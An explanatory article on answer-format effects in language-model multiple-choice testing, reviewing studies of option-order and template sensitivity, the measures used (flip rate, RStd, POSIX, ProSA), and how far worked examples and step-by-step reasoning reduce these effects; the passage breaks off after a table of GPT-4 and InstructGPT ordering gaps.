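# Do worked examples and step-by-step reasoning make language models less sensitive to answer format?

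## What are answer-format effects, and how are they measured?

A large language model is a program that continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Researchers often test these models with multiple-choice questions because software can score the answers. MMLU, a widely used collection, covers 57 subjects in the humanities, social sciences and natural sciences, with four options per question. An answer-format effect is a change in the model's answer caused by how a question is presented rather than by its content. Reordering the options or changing the punctuation can produce such an effect.

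Answer-format effects can be large enough to change how models rank. In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) moved the correct option of every MMLU question to the same letter and scored the models again. The open model llama-30B got 53.1% right in the original order, 68.2% when every correct answer was A, and 41.2% when every correct answer was D. OpenAI's gpt-3.5-turbo scored 14 points higher than llama-30B in the original order, but lower than llama-30B when every correct answer was A.

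Both models are long out of date, and newer ones vary less on this test. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated it in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* and found an accuracy gap between the best and worst letters of 3.6 percentage points for GPT-5.2 and 15.3 for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. Models look more sensitive when changed answers are counted instead of differences in accuracy. In *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026) gave 18 models the same questions with the options in six orders. ChatGPT 5.5 changed its answer at least once on 9% of the questions, and the smallest model, Qwen3.5-VL 0.8B, did so on 79%. Some of those changes would have happened without any reordering, because a model can give different answers to the same prompt.

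### The parts of a multiple-choice prompt

The prompt is the text that the model receives. For a multiple-choice question it usually looks something like this:

```
Question: Which gas do plants take in for photosynthesis?
A. oxygen
B. carbon dioxide
C. nitrogen
D. helium
Answer:
```

An experimenter could change four format details here without changing the question or the content of the options. The first is the option order, as carbon dioxide could be listed first or last. The second is the labels, which could be the numbers 1 to 4 or letters in brackets. The third is the template, which could put the word "Question" in capitals or all the options on one line. The fourth is the readout, which is the method used to determine which option the model has chosen.

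Templates need a stricter definition than the others, because a careless rewording can change a prompt's meaning. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) wrote a small grammar for templates in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. In it, a field has a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. Other rules join fields and number list items. Two templates count as equivalent if they follow the same rules with the same descriptors, so they differ only in separators, spacing, capitals and the style of item labels. Sclar and colleagues chose not to replace descriptors with synonyms, because that would have weakened the guarantee that the meaning stays the same.

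The readout, the method used to get an answer from the model, is easy to overlook because it is not part of the prompt. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token. One readout picks the most probable of the tokens A, B, C and D directly after "Answer:". Another lets the model write and then searches the text for a letter. An older method, the cloze prompt, leaves out the list of options and compares how probable each option's full text is as a continuation of the question.

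### Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning

A worked example, or few-shot demonstration, is a solved question that stands in the prompt before the test question:

```
Question: Which organ pumps blood through the body?
A. liver
B. lung
C. heart
D. kidney
Answer: C
```

A "five-shot" prompt has five worked examples and a "zero-shot" prompt has none. The examples show the model the layout and the expected kind of reply, and may also give it some information about the subject.

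With step-by-step reasoning, or chain-of-thought, the model writes out its reasoning before choosing an option. For the photosynthesis question, it might write: "Plants use light to turn carbon dioxide and water into sugar. Oxygen is a product of that process, so it is not what they take in. The answer is B." Experimenters can prompt this reasoning with an instruction, typically "Let's think step by step", or with worked examples that include reasoning. Li and colleagues tested four settings: direct answers with no examples, direct answers after five examples, reasoning with no examples, and reasoning after five examples that include reasoning. Reasoning models don't need such prompting because their training leads them to reason at length before answering.

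Worked examples and step-by-step reasoning each add format details of their own. The answers to the worked examples also have letters, which Li and colleagues point out may be unevenly distributed. With reasoning, the model's letter comes after several sentences, and researchers have to find it in the text. A study that compares letter probabilities without reasoning against written answers with reasoning therefore changes both the reasoning and the way the answer is read. Park and Lee (2026), in *One Bias Score, Two Factors*, addressed this by running a third condition on part of their material, in which the models wrote a direct answer without reasoning. The template still differed slightly, because their request for reasoning replaced the closing "Answer:".

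### Symbol binding

To answer a multiple-choice question with a letter, a model has to pick the right option and connect it to its letter. Robinson, Rytting and Wingate (2022), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering*, named the ability to make this connection symbol binding. They gave an example in which GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, failed to do this. GPT-3 answered A when the options were listed as pizza, lollipop, French beans. It answered A again when French beans came first and pizza last, which changed its answer from pizza to French beans.

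To compare models, Robinson and colleagues presented each question with its answer options in every possible order and recorded the share of orders in which the model chose its most frequent answer. With four options, the baseline is 25%. Codex and InstructGPT, which OpenAI made by training GPT-3 further, were roughly twice as consistent as GPT-3.

Their accuracy figures suggest that this difference was mostly in binding and much less in knowledge. On OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions, Codex beat GPT-3 by about 8 points (65.6% against 57.4%) with the best setting of the cloze prompt, which uses no letters. With lettered options, the lead was about 42 points (83.0% against 41.4%). A letter-based test can evidently understate a model's knowledge by a good deal when the model is weak at binding.

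*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (2024) describes the same two requirements for a question about the colour of corn: the model must predict "yellow" and then map it to the letter A. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) tested whether two small open models, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, follow this sequence. They trained probes, which are simple classifiers that try to predict one property from a model's internal activations. Just after the last option, a probe could already predict which option the model would choose. The letter of that option became predictable later, around the word "Answer".

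The winning option and the winning letter normally coincide, so Wong and colleagues separated them by randomly reassigning the letters while leaving the options' texts in place. The early signal then followed the content, and the late signal followed the letter. Experiments that replaced parts of the models' activations also supported this sequence. The study tested two small models that answered immediately, and the sequence may differ when a model writes a paragraph of reasoning before giving the letter. But the results give a reason to expect format effects at two points. The order of the options could affect which content the model selects, or it could interfere with matching that content to its letter.

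### Two explanations of order effects

Ok and colleagues describe a case that both main explanations have to account for. They asked Phi-3-mini-4k-instruct, a small open model from Microsoft, what type of energy a radiator gives off. The correct answer is heat.

| Options in order, A to D | Letter given | Content chosen |
|---|---|---|
| heat, light, solar, electrical | A | heat |
| electrical, heat, light, solar | A | electrical |
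| solar, electrical, heat, light | A | solar |
| light, solar, electrical, heat | A | light |

These four orderings are the cyclic rotations of the options. Each moves the last option to the front, so every option appears once at each letter. The model answered A every time, so it was right once and wrong three times. In the three orderings it got wrong, the option at A, which was different each time, received 0.56, 0.56 and 0.68 of the probability, and heat received the rest.

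Zheng and colleagues attribute such behaviour mainly to a prior preference for certain letter tokens. The preference shows up in simple counts. On 1,000 MMLU questions with 250 correct answers at each letter, llama-30B chose A 34.6% of the time and D 15.8%. They model the probability of a letter as proportional to a product:

observed probability of a letter ∝ prior for the letter × belief in the content beside it

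Suppose a model favours heat over solar by two to one based on their content, and its prior favours the letter A over C by three to one. If solar is option A and heat is option C, the combined odds are three to two for A, so the model answers solar. If it had favoured heat by ten to one, it would have answered heat despite the same prior.

A preference for A could still be a preference for whichever option comes first. To separate the two, Zheng and colleagues shuffled the letters, for example to B, D, A, C, so that a letter no longer indicated a position. For gpt-3.5-turbo on MMLU, the standard deviation of accuracy across letters fell only from 5.5 to 5.1 points. When they instead removed the letters and had the model write out its chosen option, it fell to 1.0. Changing the label style did not help much. Numbers lowered the standard deviation to 3.8, but lowercase letters raised it to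 6.8 and bracketed capitals to 8.1.

They concluded that the letter tokens are the primary cause and that preferences for a position in the list are weaker and less regular. Removing the letters also changes how the answer is read, since the model now produces or scores whole options, and some of the improvement may come from that change. But for the 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2, the imbalance rose slightly on two of three benchmarks when the letters were removed.

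Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2023) offer the other explanation in *Large Language Models Sensitivity to The Order of Options in Multiple-Choice Questions*. They conjecture that option order affects a model's answer only when the model is uncertain between its two or three leading options and also prefers certain positions, with the direction of that preference depending on the question. They measured the sensitivity gap, which is the difference in accuracy between the most and least favourable orderings of each question's options, chosen with knowledge of the correct answer. On a set of commonsense questions, GPT-4 scored 84.3% with the options in their original order, about 95% with the most favourable orderings and about 72% with the least favourable.

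Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's evidence for uncertainty is indirect, because they could not directly access the confidence of GPT-4 or the version of InstructGPT they used. The gap was larger on benchmarks where the models made more errors. More than 60% of the questions on which GPT-4 changed its answer were also unstable for InstructGPT, which suggests that instability depends partly on the question. When asked whether more than one option could well be right, the models said "yes" for over 94% of the unstable questions. This would be stronger evidence if compared with the rate for stable questions, since a model might say "yes" to most things. To test for positional preference, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka removed all but the two or three leading options and found that accuracy hardly changed, although the questions should have become easier.

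Zheng and colleagues objected that this work never separated the effect of an option's position from that of its letter, and that it covered only two models and a handful of tasks. *Unveiling Selection Biases* (Wei, Wu and colleagues, 2024) tested the two effects separately. One test reversed the letters but left the option contents in place. Another reversed the whole list, with each option keeping its letter. For PaLM 2, Gemini Pro and GPT-3.5 on six benchmarks, reversing the list changed more answers than reversing the letters in 17 of 18 comparisons. On MMLU, for example, GPT-3.5 changed 31.0% of its answers when the list was reversed and 24.2% when the letters were reversed. The Llama 2 models showed no consistent pattern.

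The two studies appear to conflict on whether letters or positions matter more for GPT-3.5. They used different releases of the model, which may explain part of the conflict. The measures also differed, since Zheng and colleagues looked at how unevenly accuracy was spread across the letters, whereas Wei and colleagues counted the questions on which the answer changed. An intervention can change one of these measures without changing the other.

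### The measures

The measures in common use differ in what they vary, and in whether they require the correct answers.

| Measure | Definition | Needs correct answers? |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy spread across templates | Highest minus lowest accuracy over a set of equivalent templates | Yes |
| Flip rate | Share of questions for which the chosen content is not the same under all tested orderings | No |
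| RStd | Standard deviation of accuracy across the positions that hold the correct option | Yes |
| Positional skew | Standard deviation, across letters, of the shares of answers that the flipping questions put on each letter | No |
| Repeat disagreement | Share of questions on which the answer changes when the identical prompt goes to the model twice | No |

The accuracy spread depends on the best and worst templates, so it tends to grow as an experimenter tries more of them. After searching 320 templates, Sclar and colleagues found a median spread of 6.4 points for GPT-3.5 across 53 tasks, and 56 points on the worst task. A spread over three or four templates is not comparable with that. The spread also doesn't show whether answers to individual questions change, because a model can have equal accuracy under two templates while getting different questions right.

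The flip rate does follow individual questions. It counts changes in the content of the chosen answer, not in its letter, so the radiator question counts as a flip even though the letter never changed. Like the spread, it can rise but not fall as orderings are added. Ok and colleagues ran part of their material under all 24 orders of four options and found an average flip rate of 0.47, against 0.38 for the four cyclic rotations alone. Wei and colleagues compared two orderings per question and Paruchuri and colleagues compared six, so their percentages are not directly comparable.

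Zheng and colleagues used RStd to measure the results of their tests with scrambled and missing letters. They computed it from a single ordering, assuming that the correct answers were randomly distributed across the letters. Hanna and Feng (2026), in *A, B, C, or Stable?*, show how that assumption can fail. In one of their methods, the model rated each option without seeing the others, so position could not affect the ratings. GPT-4.1 mini still scored only 77.4% on MMLU questions with the correct answer at D, because a model cannot judge options such as "all of the above" in isolation. In their sample, 41 questions had a correct answer of that type, and 37 of these placed it at D. Without such questions, the model's score on D questions was 82.6%.

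For their other methods Hanna and Feng therefore pooled the answers over all cyclic rotations, so that every question contributes once to every position. (Options that refer to other options are awkward for any reordering test. Moving "all of the above" to the top of the list arguably changes the question and not only its format.)

Even with RStd computed in this way, it and the flip rate can give different results. Llama-3.1-8B changed its answer on 54.7% of MMLU questions when it answered directly and on 53.3% when it reasoned first, a difference within the margin of error, but its RStd fell from 5.56 to 0.81. A study could therefore conclude that reasoning nearly eliminated the bias or that it had no effect, depending on whether it reported only RStd or only the flip rate.

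### How the flip rate and the positional skew combine

Ok and colleagues found that an exact relation involving the share of answers on each letter accounts for results of this kind. If those shares are uneven, their standard deviation is above zero, and researchers have commonly treated measures like this as bias scores.

Each question in a set has K options and is asked once under each of the K cyclic rotations of those options. The share of all answers that fall on letter r is f(r), and the flip rate is F.

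A question is stable if the model chooses the same content in all K rotations. That content appears once at each letter, so the model picks each letter once. A stable question therefore contributes a share of exactly 1/K to every letter, whether the chosen content is right or wrong.

The remaining questions are those that flip. Write g(r) for the share of their answers that falls on letter r. Stable questions make up a fraction 1 − F of the total and flipping questions a fraction F, so the overall share is the weighted average:

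f(r) = (1 − F) × 1/K + F × g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides gives

f(r) − 1/K = F × (g(r) − 1/K)

The left side is the distance of a letter's share from an even split. For every letter, it is F times the corresponding distance among the flipping questions alone. A standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance, so it scales by the same factor:

standard deviation of letter shares = flip rate × positional skew

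For example, if a model answers 100 four-option questions in four rotations each, it gives 400 answers. Suppose that 20 of the questions flip and that the model answers A on these in every rotation. The 80 stable questions put 80 answers on each letter, and the 20 flipping questions add 80 more to A. The letter shares are then 160/400 for A and 80/400 for each of the others, or 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.087. Among the flipping questions alone, the shares are 1, 0, 0 and 0, with a standard deviation of 0.433. Multiplying 0.433 by 0.20, the share of questions that flip, gives the overall standard deviation of 0.087.

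Now suppose that a second model flips on 40 questions, always answering A on ten of them, B on another ten, and likewise for C and D. The flipping questions are spread evenly over the letters, so the positional skew and the standard deviation of the letter shares are both zero. The second model therefore scores as unbiased, although it changes twice as many answers as the first.

Similarly, when the correct option is at a given letter, the model's correct answers consist of all the stable questions it gets right plus some fraction of the flipping ones. RStd over balanced rotations is therefore the flip rate times the standard deviation of that fraction across the letters. In the first example, if 70 of the 80 stable questions are correct, accuracy is 90% with every correct option at A and 70% with every correct option at any other letter.

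For the Llama result from Hanna and Feng, the same calculation, RStd divided by the flip rate, gives about 0.10 for direct answers and about 0.015 with reasoning. Reasoning did not change the number of unstable questions, but it removed most of the tendency for the model to get those questions right when the correct answer was at some letters and wrong when it was at others.

The relation holds for any set of orderings in which each option appears equally often in each position. For random sets of four orderings, the product typically differed from the true standard deviation by about a sixth, but Ok and colleagues give a correction that doesn't require knowing the correct answers. They also stress that the relation is an arithmetic identity, so it shows how the score is composed but doesn't explain why a model flips or leans.

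To find the causes, they examined 41 open models on 12 benchmarks and found support for both explanations. Flips were concentrated on questions where the model's two leading options were close in probability. In a random pair of one flipping and one stable question, the flipping one had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. Some of this could be because hard questions are unstable, but the flipping question still had the smaller gap 76% of the time among questions the model got wrong under every ordering. The direction of the flips followed the model's prior for the letters. On four-option benchmarks, the letters that attracted the flipping answers closely matched an independently estimated prior, with a median cosine similarity of 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. The median was −0.10 when the prior's letters were scrambled.

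How often answers change thus correlates with uncertainty between the leading options, which Pezeshkpour and Hruschka emphasised, while the options they change to correlate with the letter prior that Zheng and colleagues proposed. Both factors are present in the radiator question, where the model's preference for "heat" is not much stronger than its consistent bias toward the letter A. The evidence on uncertainty is correlational, and Ok and colleagues leave open whether uncertainty causes the changes. Their data also cannot show whether the bias is toward the letter or the position, because A is always the first option under cyclic rotations.

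### Removal and shrinking

Many current models would still flip some answers even if worked examples or reasoning removed the effect of option order, so a flip rate of zero is the wrong target for them. Models that companies serve over the internet can give different answers to the identical prompt, even at temperature 0, the setting meant to switch off random sampling.

Ok and colleagues measured this repeat disagreement for three OpenAI models on 535 MMLU questions and compared it with the disagreement between two different orderings.

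| Model | Flip rate, four orderings | Changed answers, same prompt twice | Changed answers, two orderings |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-6.1-sol | 3.6% | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 11.6% | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| gpt-6-luna | 34.2% | 16.8% | 21.0% |

The flip rate and the repeat disagreement have to be compared over equal numbers of calls, because more calls have more chances to disagree. Over two calls per question, gpt-6-luna had a flip rate of 21.0% and a repeat disagreement of 16.8%. That difference was statistically significant, but the differences for the other two models were not. Comparing gpt-6-luna's four-call flip rate of 34.2% with its two-call repeat disagreement would make order appear to cause half of the changes.

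Paruchuri and colleagues sent each question six times in its original ordering and measured the share of questions on which the answer changed. They then subtracted that share from the flip rate over six different orderings. For two Gemini models on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU, about 51% to 75% of the flip rate remained, so order did affect the answers, but between a quarter and a half of the raw flip rate was noise.

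These controls suggest that a method should count as removing the effect of option order if reordering changes no more answers than the same number of identical repeats. For open models that always take the most probable token, repeats should give identical answers, so the standard is a flip rate of zero. The same test applies to templates, comparing a change of template with a second run of the old one. Failing to find a difference doesn't show that none exists, because a test with a few hundred questions can easily miss an excess of a percentage point or two.

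Any reduction short of that counts as shrinking the effect. For example, the effect has shrunk if the flip rate falls from 40% to 15% and the noise floor is 5%. A fall in RStd or in the standard deviation of the letter shares, even to zero, also counts only as shrinking unless the excess flips disappear too. The second model in the example above had a score of zero but still changed 40 answers in 100. Each format detail needs a separate test, because a prompt that makes a model less sensitive to reordering may leave it just as dependent on the template or the readout.

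All of these figures need to be reported alongside accuracy. A model that picks the same wrong option in every ordering has a flip rate of zero. A lower flip rate can also result from higher accuracy, since a model that is nearly always right rarely changes its answer.

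## Do worked examples reduce sensitivity to the prompt template?

A single worked example reduces most tested models' sensitivity to the template, often by half or more. A second or third example adds little, and some sensitivity remains. Most of this evidence comes from open models. Each study measures sensitivity with its own index, and a large fall in an index doesn't always mean that the model changes fewer answers when the template changes.

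### Accuracy with one example and with five

Sclar and colleagues found that large template effects remained when they increased the number of examples from one to five. They used 53 tasks from Super-NaturalInstructions, a collection of language tasks with written instructions. Nineteen were multiple-choice and the rest were classification. For each task, they sampled ten templates equivalent to the original under their grammar.

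Each prompt consisted of an instruction, the worked examples and the test question. The examples had the same template as the test question, and the instruction changed to match when necessary. For instance, if a template relabelled the options from A and B to I and II, the instruction asked for I or II. The examples and their order stayed fixed for a given task and number of examples, so they could not cause the differences in accuracy.

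The median spread between the best and worst of the ten templates was 7.5 percentage points, and several tasks had spreads above 70 points. The search for Llama-2-70B covered 320 templates. With one example in the prompt, the median spread was 17.1 points, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 29.2 points, and the largest spread was 87.6 points. With five examples, a quarter of the tasks had a spread of at least 31.0 points, and the largest was 84.1 points.

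One example therefore doesn't make a model insensitive to the template, and adding four more hardly helps. But these results can't show whether the first example helps, because every prompt contained at least one.

In these tests, the model's answer was the valid option with the highest probability. When Sclar and colleagues instead checked the text the models wrote, the spreads grew, with medians between 12 and 28 points depending on the model. Under some templates, the models often wrote invalid answers. Across combinations of task and template, the share of valid answers correlated strongly with accuracy, and more examples did not weaken this link. For Falcon-7B, the correlation was 0.94 with one example and 0.93 with five. For Llama-2-7B, it was 0.70 with one and 0.76 with five.

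Which template scores higher can depend on whether answers are read from option probabilities or from the written text. One task was to identify the type of stereotype in a short passage. With colons after the words "passage" and "answer", accuracy was 4.3% by option probabilities and 61.2% by written text. Without the colons, it was 82.6% by probabilities and 33.2% by text.

### From no examples to one

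Chatterjee, Bhatia and colleagues (2024), in *POSIX*, did include prompts without examples. Their index, also called POSIX, starts from a set of prompts that ask the same question in different ways. The model responds to each prompt. The index then measures how much the probability of a response changes when another prompt from the set replaces the one that produced it:

sensitivity = average over pairs of prompts i and j of |log P(response j given prompt i) − log P(response j given prompt j)| ÷ number of tokens in response j

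With the logarithm, a doubling and a halving count as equally large changes, and the division makes short and long responses comparable. The index for a benchmark is the average over its questions. A value of 0 means the choice of prompt does not affect these probabilities. A value of 0.69 corresponds to a typical change by a factor of two per token, and 1.10 to a factor of three. The index does not measure whether a response is correct. It can also be above zero when the model gives the same response to every prompt, because the probability of that response may still vary.

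For the test on MMLU, Chatterjee and colleagues wrote 20 alternative templates based on Sclar and colleagues' grammar, and the models generated five tokens per response. The table gives the index for template changes.

| Worked examples | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-7B-chat | Mistral-7B | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.120 | 0.809 | 1.222 | 1.464 |
| 1 | 0.513 | 0.357 | 0.200 | 1.387 |
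| 2 | 0.482 | 0.272 | 0.225 | 1.128 |
| 3 | 0.554 | 0.249 | 0.230 | 1.101 |

The first example lowered the index by 54% for Llama-2-7B, 56% for its chat version and 84% for Mistral-7B. Adding two more lowered it a little further for the chat model but raised it slightly for Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B-Instruct was the most sensitive of the four models without examples, yet one example lowered its index by only 5%, and three lowered it by 25%. It is unclear why this model benefited so little.

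Examples also made the models less sensitive to misspellings and paraphrases, but those had smaller effects to begin with. For Llama-2-7B, one example reduced the index for paraphrases from 0.160 to 0.035. The index for templates was still about 15 times as high.

Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProSA*, based their index on correctness instead. For each question, they compare every pair of prompts and count the pairs in which the model is right under one prompt and wrong under the other. If the model is right under m of n prompts, the index for that question is

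sensitivity = m × (n − m) ÷ (n × (n − 1) ÷ 2)

The ProSA index is the average of the scores for each question. With 12 prompts, a question scores 0 if the model is right under all of them or wrong under all, 0.17 if it fails under just one, and the maximum of 0.55 if it is right under exactly six. Zhuo and colleagues generally regard an index below 0.1 as high robustness. Unlike the flip rate, the index does not count changes from one wrong answer to another.

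They tested four of Alibaba's open Qwen1.5 models, with 7 billion to 110 billion parameters (the numerical values a model learns in training). The prompts contained 0, 1, 3, 5 or 7 examples. The questions came from CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge with five options per question, and ARC-Challenge, which has school science questions with four options. The 12 prompts differed in more than their template. Some gave the model a role to play, made an emotional appeal or specified the form of the output, so the results reflect sensitivity to wording as well as layout.

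Examples made all four models less sensitive to the prompt template, and the first example had the largest effect. On CommonsenseQA, the models were about equally sensitive without examples, but the larger ones became less sensitive than the smaller ones as the number of examples grew. The same trend appeared on ARC-Challenge.

On ARC-Challenge, sensitivity fell noticeably although accuracy did not improve significantly. Higher accuracy can lower the ProSA index by itself. With 12 prompts, the index can be at most 0.46 if a model's average accuracy is 70%, and at most 0.20 if it is 90%. But a fall without a gain in accuracy must come from more consistent results on individual questions. For example, suppose a model answers each of two questions correctly under half of the prompts. Its accuracy is 50% and its index is 0.55. If a worked example makes it always right on one question and always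 wrong on the other, its accuracy is still 50%, but its index is 0.

### Newer models

In *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied how changing the template affects the way a model reaches its decision internally. They studied 50 open models, including the Qwen3 series, and tested some of them with one, two and three examples.

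An interaction, in their sense, is the effect that a group of words has on the output only when all of them are present. To compute it, they replace words of the question and options with a mask token and record how the model's log-odds for the correct answer change. For a group of two words, the calculation is

interaction = output with both words − output with only the first − output with only the second + output with neither

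Larger groups follow the same pattern of alternating additions and subtractions. The interactions of all groups, plus the output for a fully masked input, add up exactly to the model's output. Most interactions are close to zero, so Qin and colleagues compare only the stronger ones.

One of their questions asks which animal does not lay eggs, and the correct option is dogs. A small change to the template, such as "ANSWERS" for "Answers", switched the model's answer from dogs to chickens. The interaction between "lay" and "eggs" hardly changed, from 0.62 to 0.61, but the interaction between "NOT", "lay", "eggs" and "dogs" fell from 0.52 to −0.06.

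Their index divides the change in each interaction by the interaction's average size under the two templates, then averages the results. An interaction that stays the same contributes 0, one that doubles contributes 0.67, and one that changes sign contributes 2. Without examples, the 50 models scored between 1.27 and 1.75, so even the most stable model's interactions changed a lot when only capitals, colons or option markers changed.

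Adding one example reduced this index in every model that Qin and colleagues tested with examples. For most of them, the first example had a larger effect than later ones, as in the two 2024 studies. The pattern held on ARC, MMLU and open-ended tasks.

Two features of the test may exaggerate the effect of the first example. Qin and colleagues used the pair of templates to which the models had been most sensitive without examples, but the models may be more sensitive to a different pair once examples are added. Their prompts with examples also begin with an instruction to choose the best answer and give only its letter, which the zero-shot templates they print do not have. Some of the initial drop in sensitivity could come from that instruction. It can't explain the smaller drops after the second and third examples, because all of those prompts include it.

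The improvement was also uneven, as examples mainly stabilised interactions between few words, which were already the most stable. Interactions involving more than two thirds of the words remained highly sensitive to the template. Qin and colleagues conclude that simple combinations of words are much easier for models to stabilise than complex ones.

A lower index doesn't necessarily mean fewer changed answers. In the case studies, 60% to 80% of the stronger interactions were unstable even when the model's answer stayed the same. Models with a lower index tended to answer more consistently across templates, but this result compares different models, not prompts with and without examples.

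*Few-Shot Large Language Models for Actionable Triage Categorization of Online Patient Inquiries* (2026) compared 0, 4 and 12 examples on a task that sorts patients' questions by how they should be handled. The average macro-F1, a score that gives each category equal weight, was 0.351 with no examples, 0.356 with four and 0.406 with twelve. Claude Haiku 4.5 improved with each increase, Qwen3-8B did best with four examples, and Llama-3.1-8B did worse with four than with none. Because the template stayed the same, the comparison shows only how much the number of examples matters, although the paper calls it a test of prompt sensitivity.

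### What an example teaches the model

Worked examples show the model what form its answer should take, such as a letter instead of the full text of an option or the start of an explanation. They should therefore raise the total probability the model gives to the valid answers.

In *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023) added up the probabilities that six models gave to the answer options in MMLU, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA. They tested the models with 0, 1, 2, 4 and 8 examples, using prompts that showed only the question, the question with a list of options, or the question with lettered options. When the prompt showed the options, one example greatly increased their total probability. With one example and lettered options, the total was close to 100% for all six models.

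Accuracy hardly changed as the number of examples grew, and a separate zero-shot test on MMLU suggests why. Showing the models the options without the question raised the total probability they gave those options from 0% to 67% on average. Adding the question raised that total by about 3 points and accuracy by about 12 points. The models use the list of options mostly to identify what counts as an answer, and the question helps them choose between the options.

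The relation between total probability and accuracy also depended on the model. Across the prompts for MMLU, the rank correlation was 1.00 for FLAN-T5 and 0.98 for text-davinci-003, which were both further trained to follow instructions. It was −0.84 for both OPT-30B and GPT-3 curie, which were trained only to predict text and were most accurate when the prompt did not list the options. The negative correlations therefore reflect the choice of prompt as well as the number of examples.

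Raising the total probability of the valid answers affects some readouts more than others. Suppose a model gives B a probability of 0.02, A 0.01, and nearly all the rest to words that are not valid answers. A readout that compares only the letters selects B, and it still does if an example raises the probabilities to 0.66 for B and 0.33 for A. But a readout that uses the model's written text would probably have found no valid answer before the example, and now finds B. Examples can therefore remove template effects that come from invalid replies without changing which valid option the model gives the highest probability.

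The same shift can lower the POSIX index without making any answers more consistent. Suppose that the model assigns probabilities of 0.60 to B and 0.30 to A under one template, and 0.20 to B and 0.10 to A under another, with the rest spread over many other tokens. B is twice as probable as A under both templates, but its probability differs between them by a factor of three, so the index is 1.10. If adding one example raises the probabilities to 0.66 and 0.33 under both templates, the index falls to 0, even though the answer was already B under both.

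We don't know how much of the measured fall in POSIX comes from this. The responses in that study were five tokens long, so POSIX also covers the text after the letter, which a worked example would make more uniform too.

Chatterjee and colleagues also found evidence that familiarity with the form of the task matters. They trained Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B on FLAN, a large collection of tasks. With no worked examples in the prompt, this training lowered the template index from 1.120 to 0.229 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.222 to 0.668 for Mistral-7B. Both models became somewhat more sensitive to misspellings, so the training did not make them more robust in general. Chatterjee and colleagues suggest that the improvement came from FLAN's many multiple-choice questions and varied templates.

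However, learning the form of the answer can't easily explain the ProSA result on ARC-Challenge. If the first example had mainly replaced invalid replies with valid ones, some of the new replies should have been correct, raising accuracy. The example may also have made the models' choices between the options more consistent. Zhuo and colleagues found that three other models were more confident on questions where the prompt made little difference, but they did not test whether examples reduce sensitivity by raising confidence.

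Adding examples can also make even a fairly large model worse at keeping to the required answer format. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) asked models to sort news articles into four categories and reply with only the category's name. Llama 3.3 70B had trouble keeping to this format, which the paper attributes to the prompt getting longer as examples were added. Because prompt length and the number of examples increased together, it is hard to tell which was responsible.

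### Why the studies seem to disagree

Sclar and colleagues emphasise that examples do not eliminate template effects, whereas the later studies emphasise that examples reduce them. The studies differ mostly in how many examples they compare.

| Study | What changes between prompts | Index | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sclar and colleagues | Separators, spacing, capitals, item labels | Highest minus lowest accuracy | 1, 5 |
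| Chatterjee and colleagues | Templates from a similar grammar | Change in the probability of a response | 0, 1, 2, 3 |
| Zhuo and colleagues | Wording, role, output requirements | Pairs of prompts that differ in correctness | 0, 1, 3, 5, 7 |
| Qin and colleagues | Capitals and colons | Change in interactions between words | 0, 1, 2, 3 |

All three studies with a zero-shot condition found that the first example usually had the largest effect. Sclar and colleagues, who found little improvement, began their comparison with one example. Their results are compatible with those of Chatterjee and colleagues for Llama-2-7B, which both studies tested. Chatterjee and colleagues found that the model's POSIX index fell by half with the first example and then stayed about the same, so they too would have found little improvement if they had started with one example.

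The choice of index accounts for some of the remaining difference, because the indices other than the accuracy spread are averages over pairs of prompts or interactions. If a worked example fixes eight out of ten templates but leaves the worst one as it was, the average improves and the spread may not. The average is a reasonable guide to the risk for someone who has to pick a template without testing it. The spread is more relevant to someone comparing published scores, since those may come from an unusually good or bad template. Sclar and colleagues found that, even with one or five examples in the prompt, changing the template reversed a lead of at least two points between Llama-2-13B and Llama-2-70B into an equally large deficit about 14% of the time.

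None of these few-shot results is a flip rate, meaning how often the chosen option changes between equivalent templates. The ProSA index comes closest, but it misses changes between wrong answers, and its prompts vary in wording. A more direct test would measure the flip rate with and without examples, for both letter probabilities and written answers. That would show whether examples make the choice itself more consistent or only the form of the reply.

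The template of the examples could also matter. Sclar and colleagues and Qin and colleagues both wrote the examples in the same template as the test question. This shows the model the test question's layout in advance, but it also repeats every change of template. With five examples, an altered separator appears in six questions instead of one, which could offset some of the benefit. In an application, the examples are often fixed while users lay out their questions in their own ways, so the two templates differ. Results from matched templates may not carry over to that case.

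## Do worked examples reduce sensitivity to option order?

Worked examples usually make models only slightly less sensitive to option order, though they reduce sensitivity to templates much more. After a few examples, most models' accuracy depends somewhat less on which letter is correct, but some models favour one letter more strongly than before. One likely reason is that the answer letters in the examples can influence the model's choice.

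### The most and least favourable orderings

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka tested GPT-4 and InstructGPT with zero, one, two and five examples. For each test question, they used the most similar questions from a pool of 100 as examples. The tests covered CommonsenseQA, a set of three-option logical deduction puzzles, and three MMLU subjects. The table gives the sensitivity gap between the most and least favourable orderings, in percentage points.

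| Questions | GPT-4, no examples | One | Two | Five | InstructGPT, no examples | One | Two | Five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 22.9 | 15.2 | 16.5 | 16.1 | 43.1 | 38.7 | 30.9 | 31.8 |
| Logical deduction | 13.1 | 13.0 | 9.4 | 10.3 | 74.1 | 81.0 | 79.6 | 78.7 |
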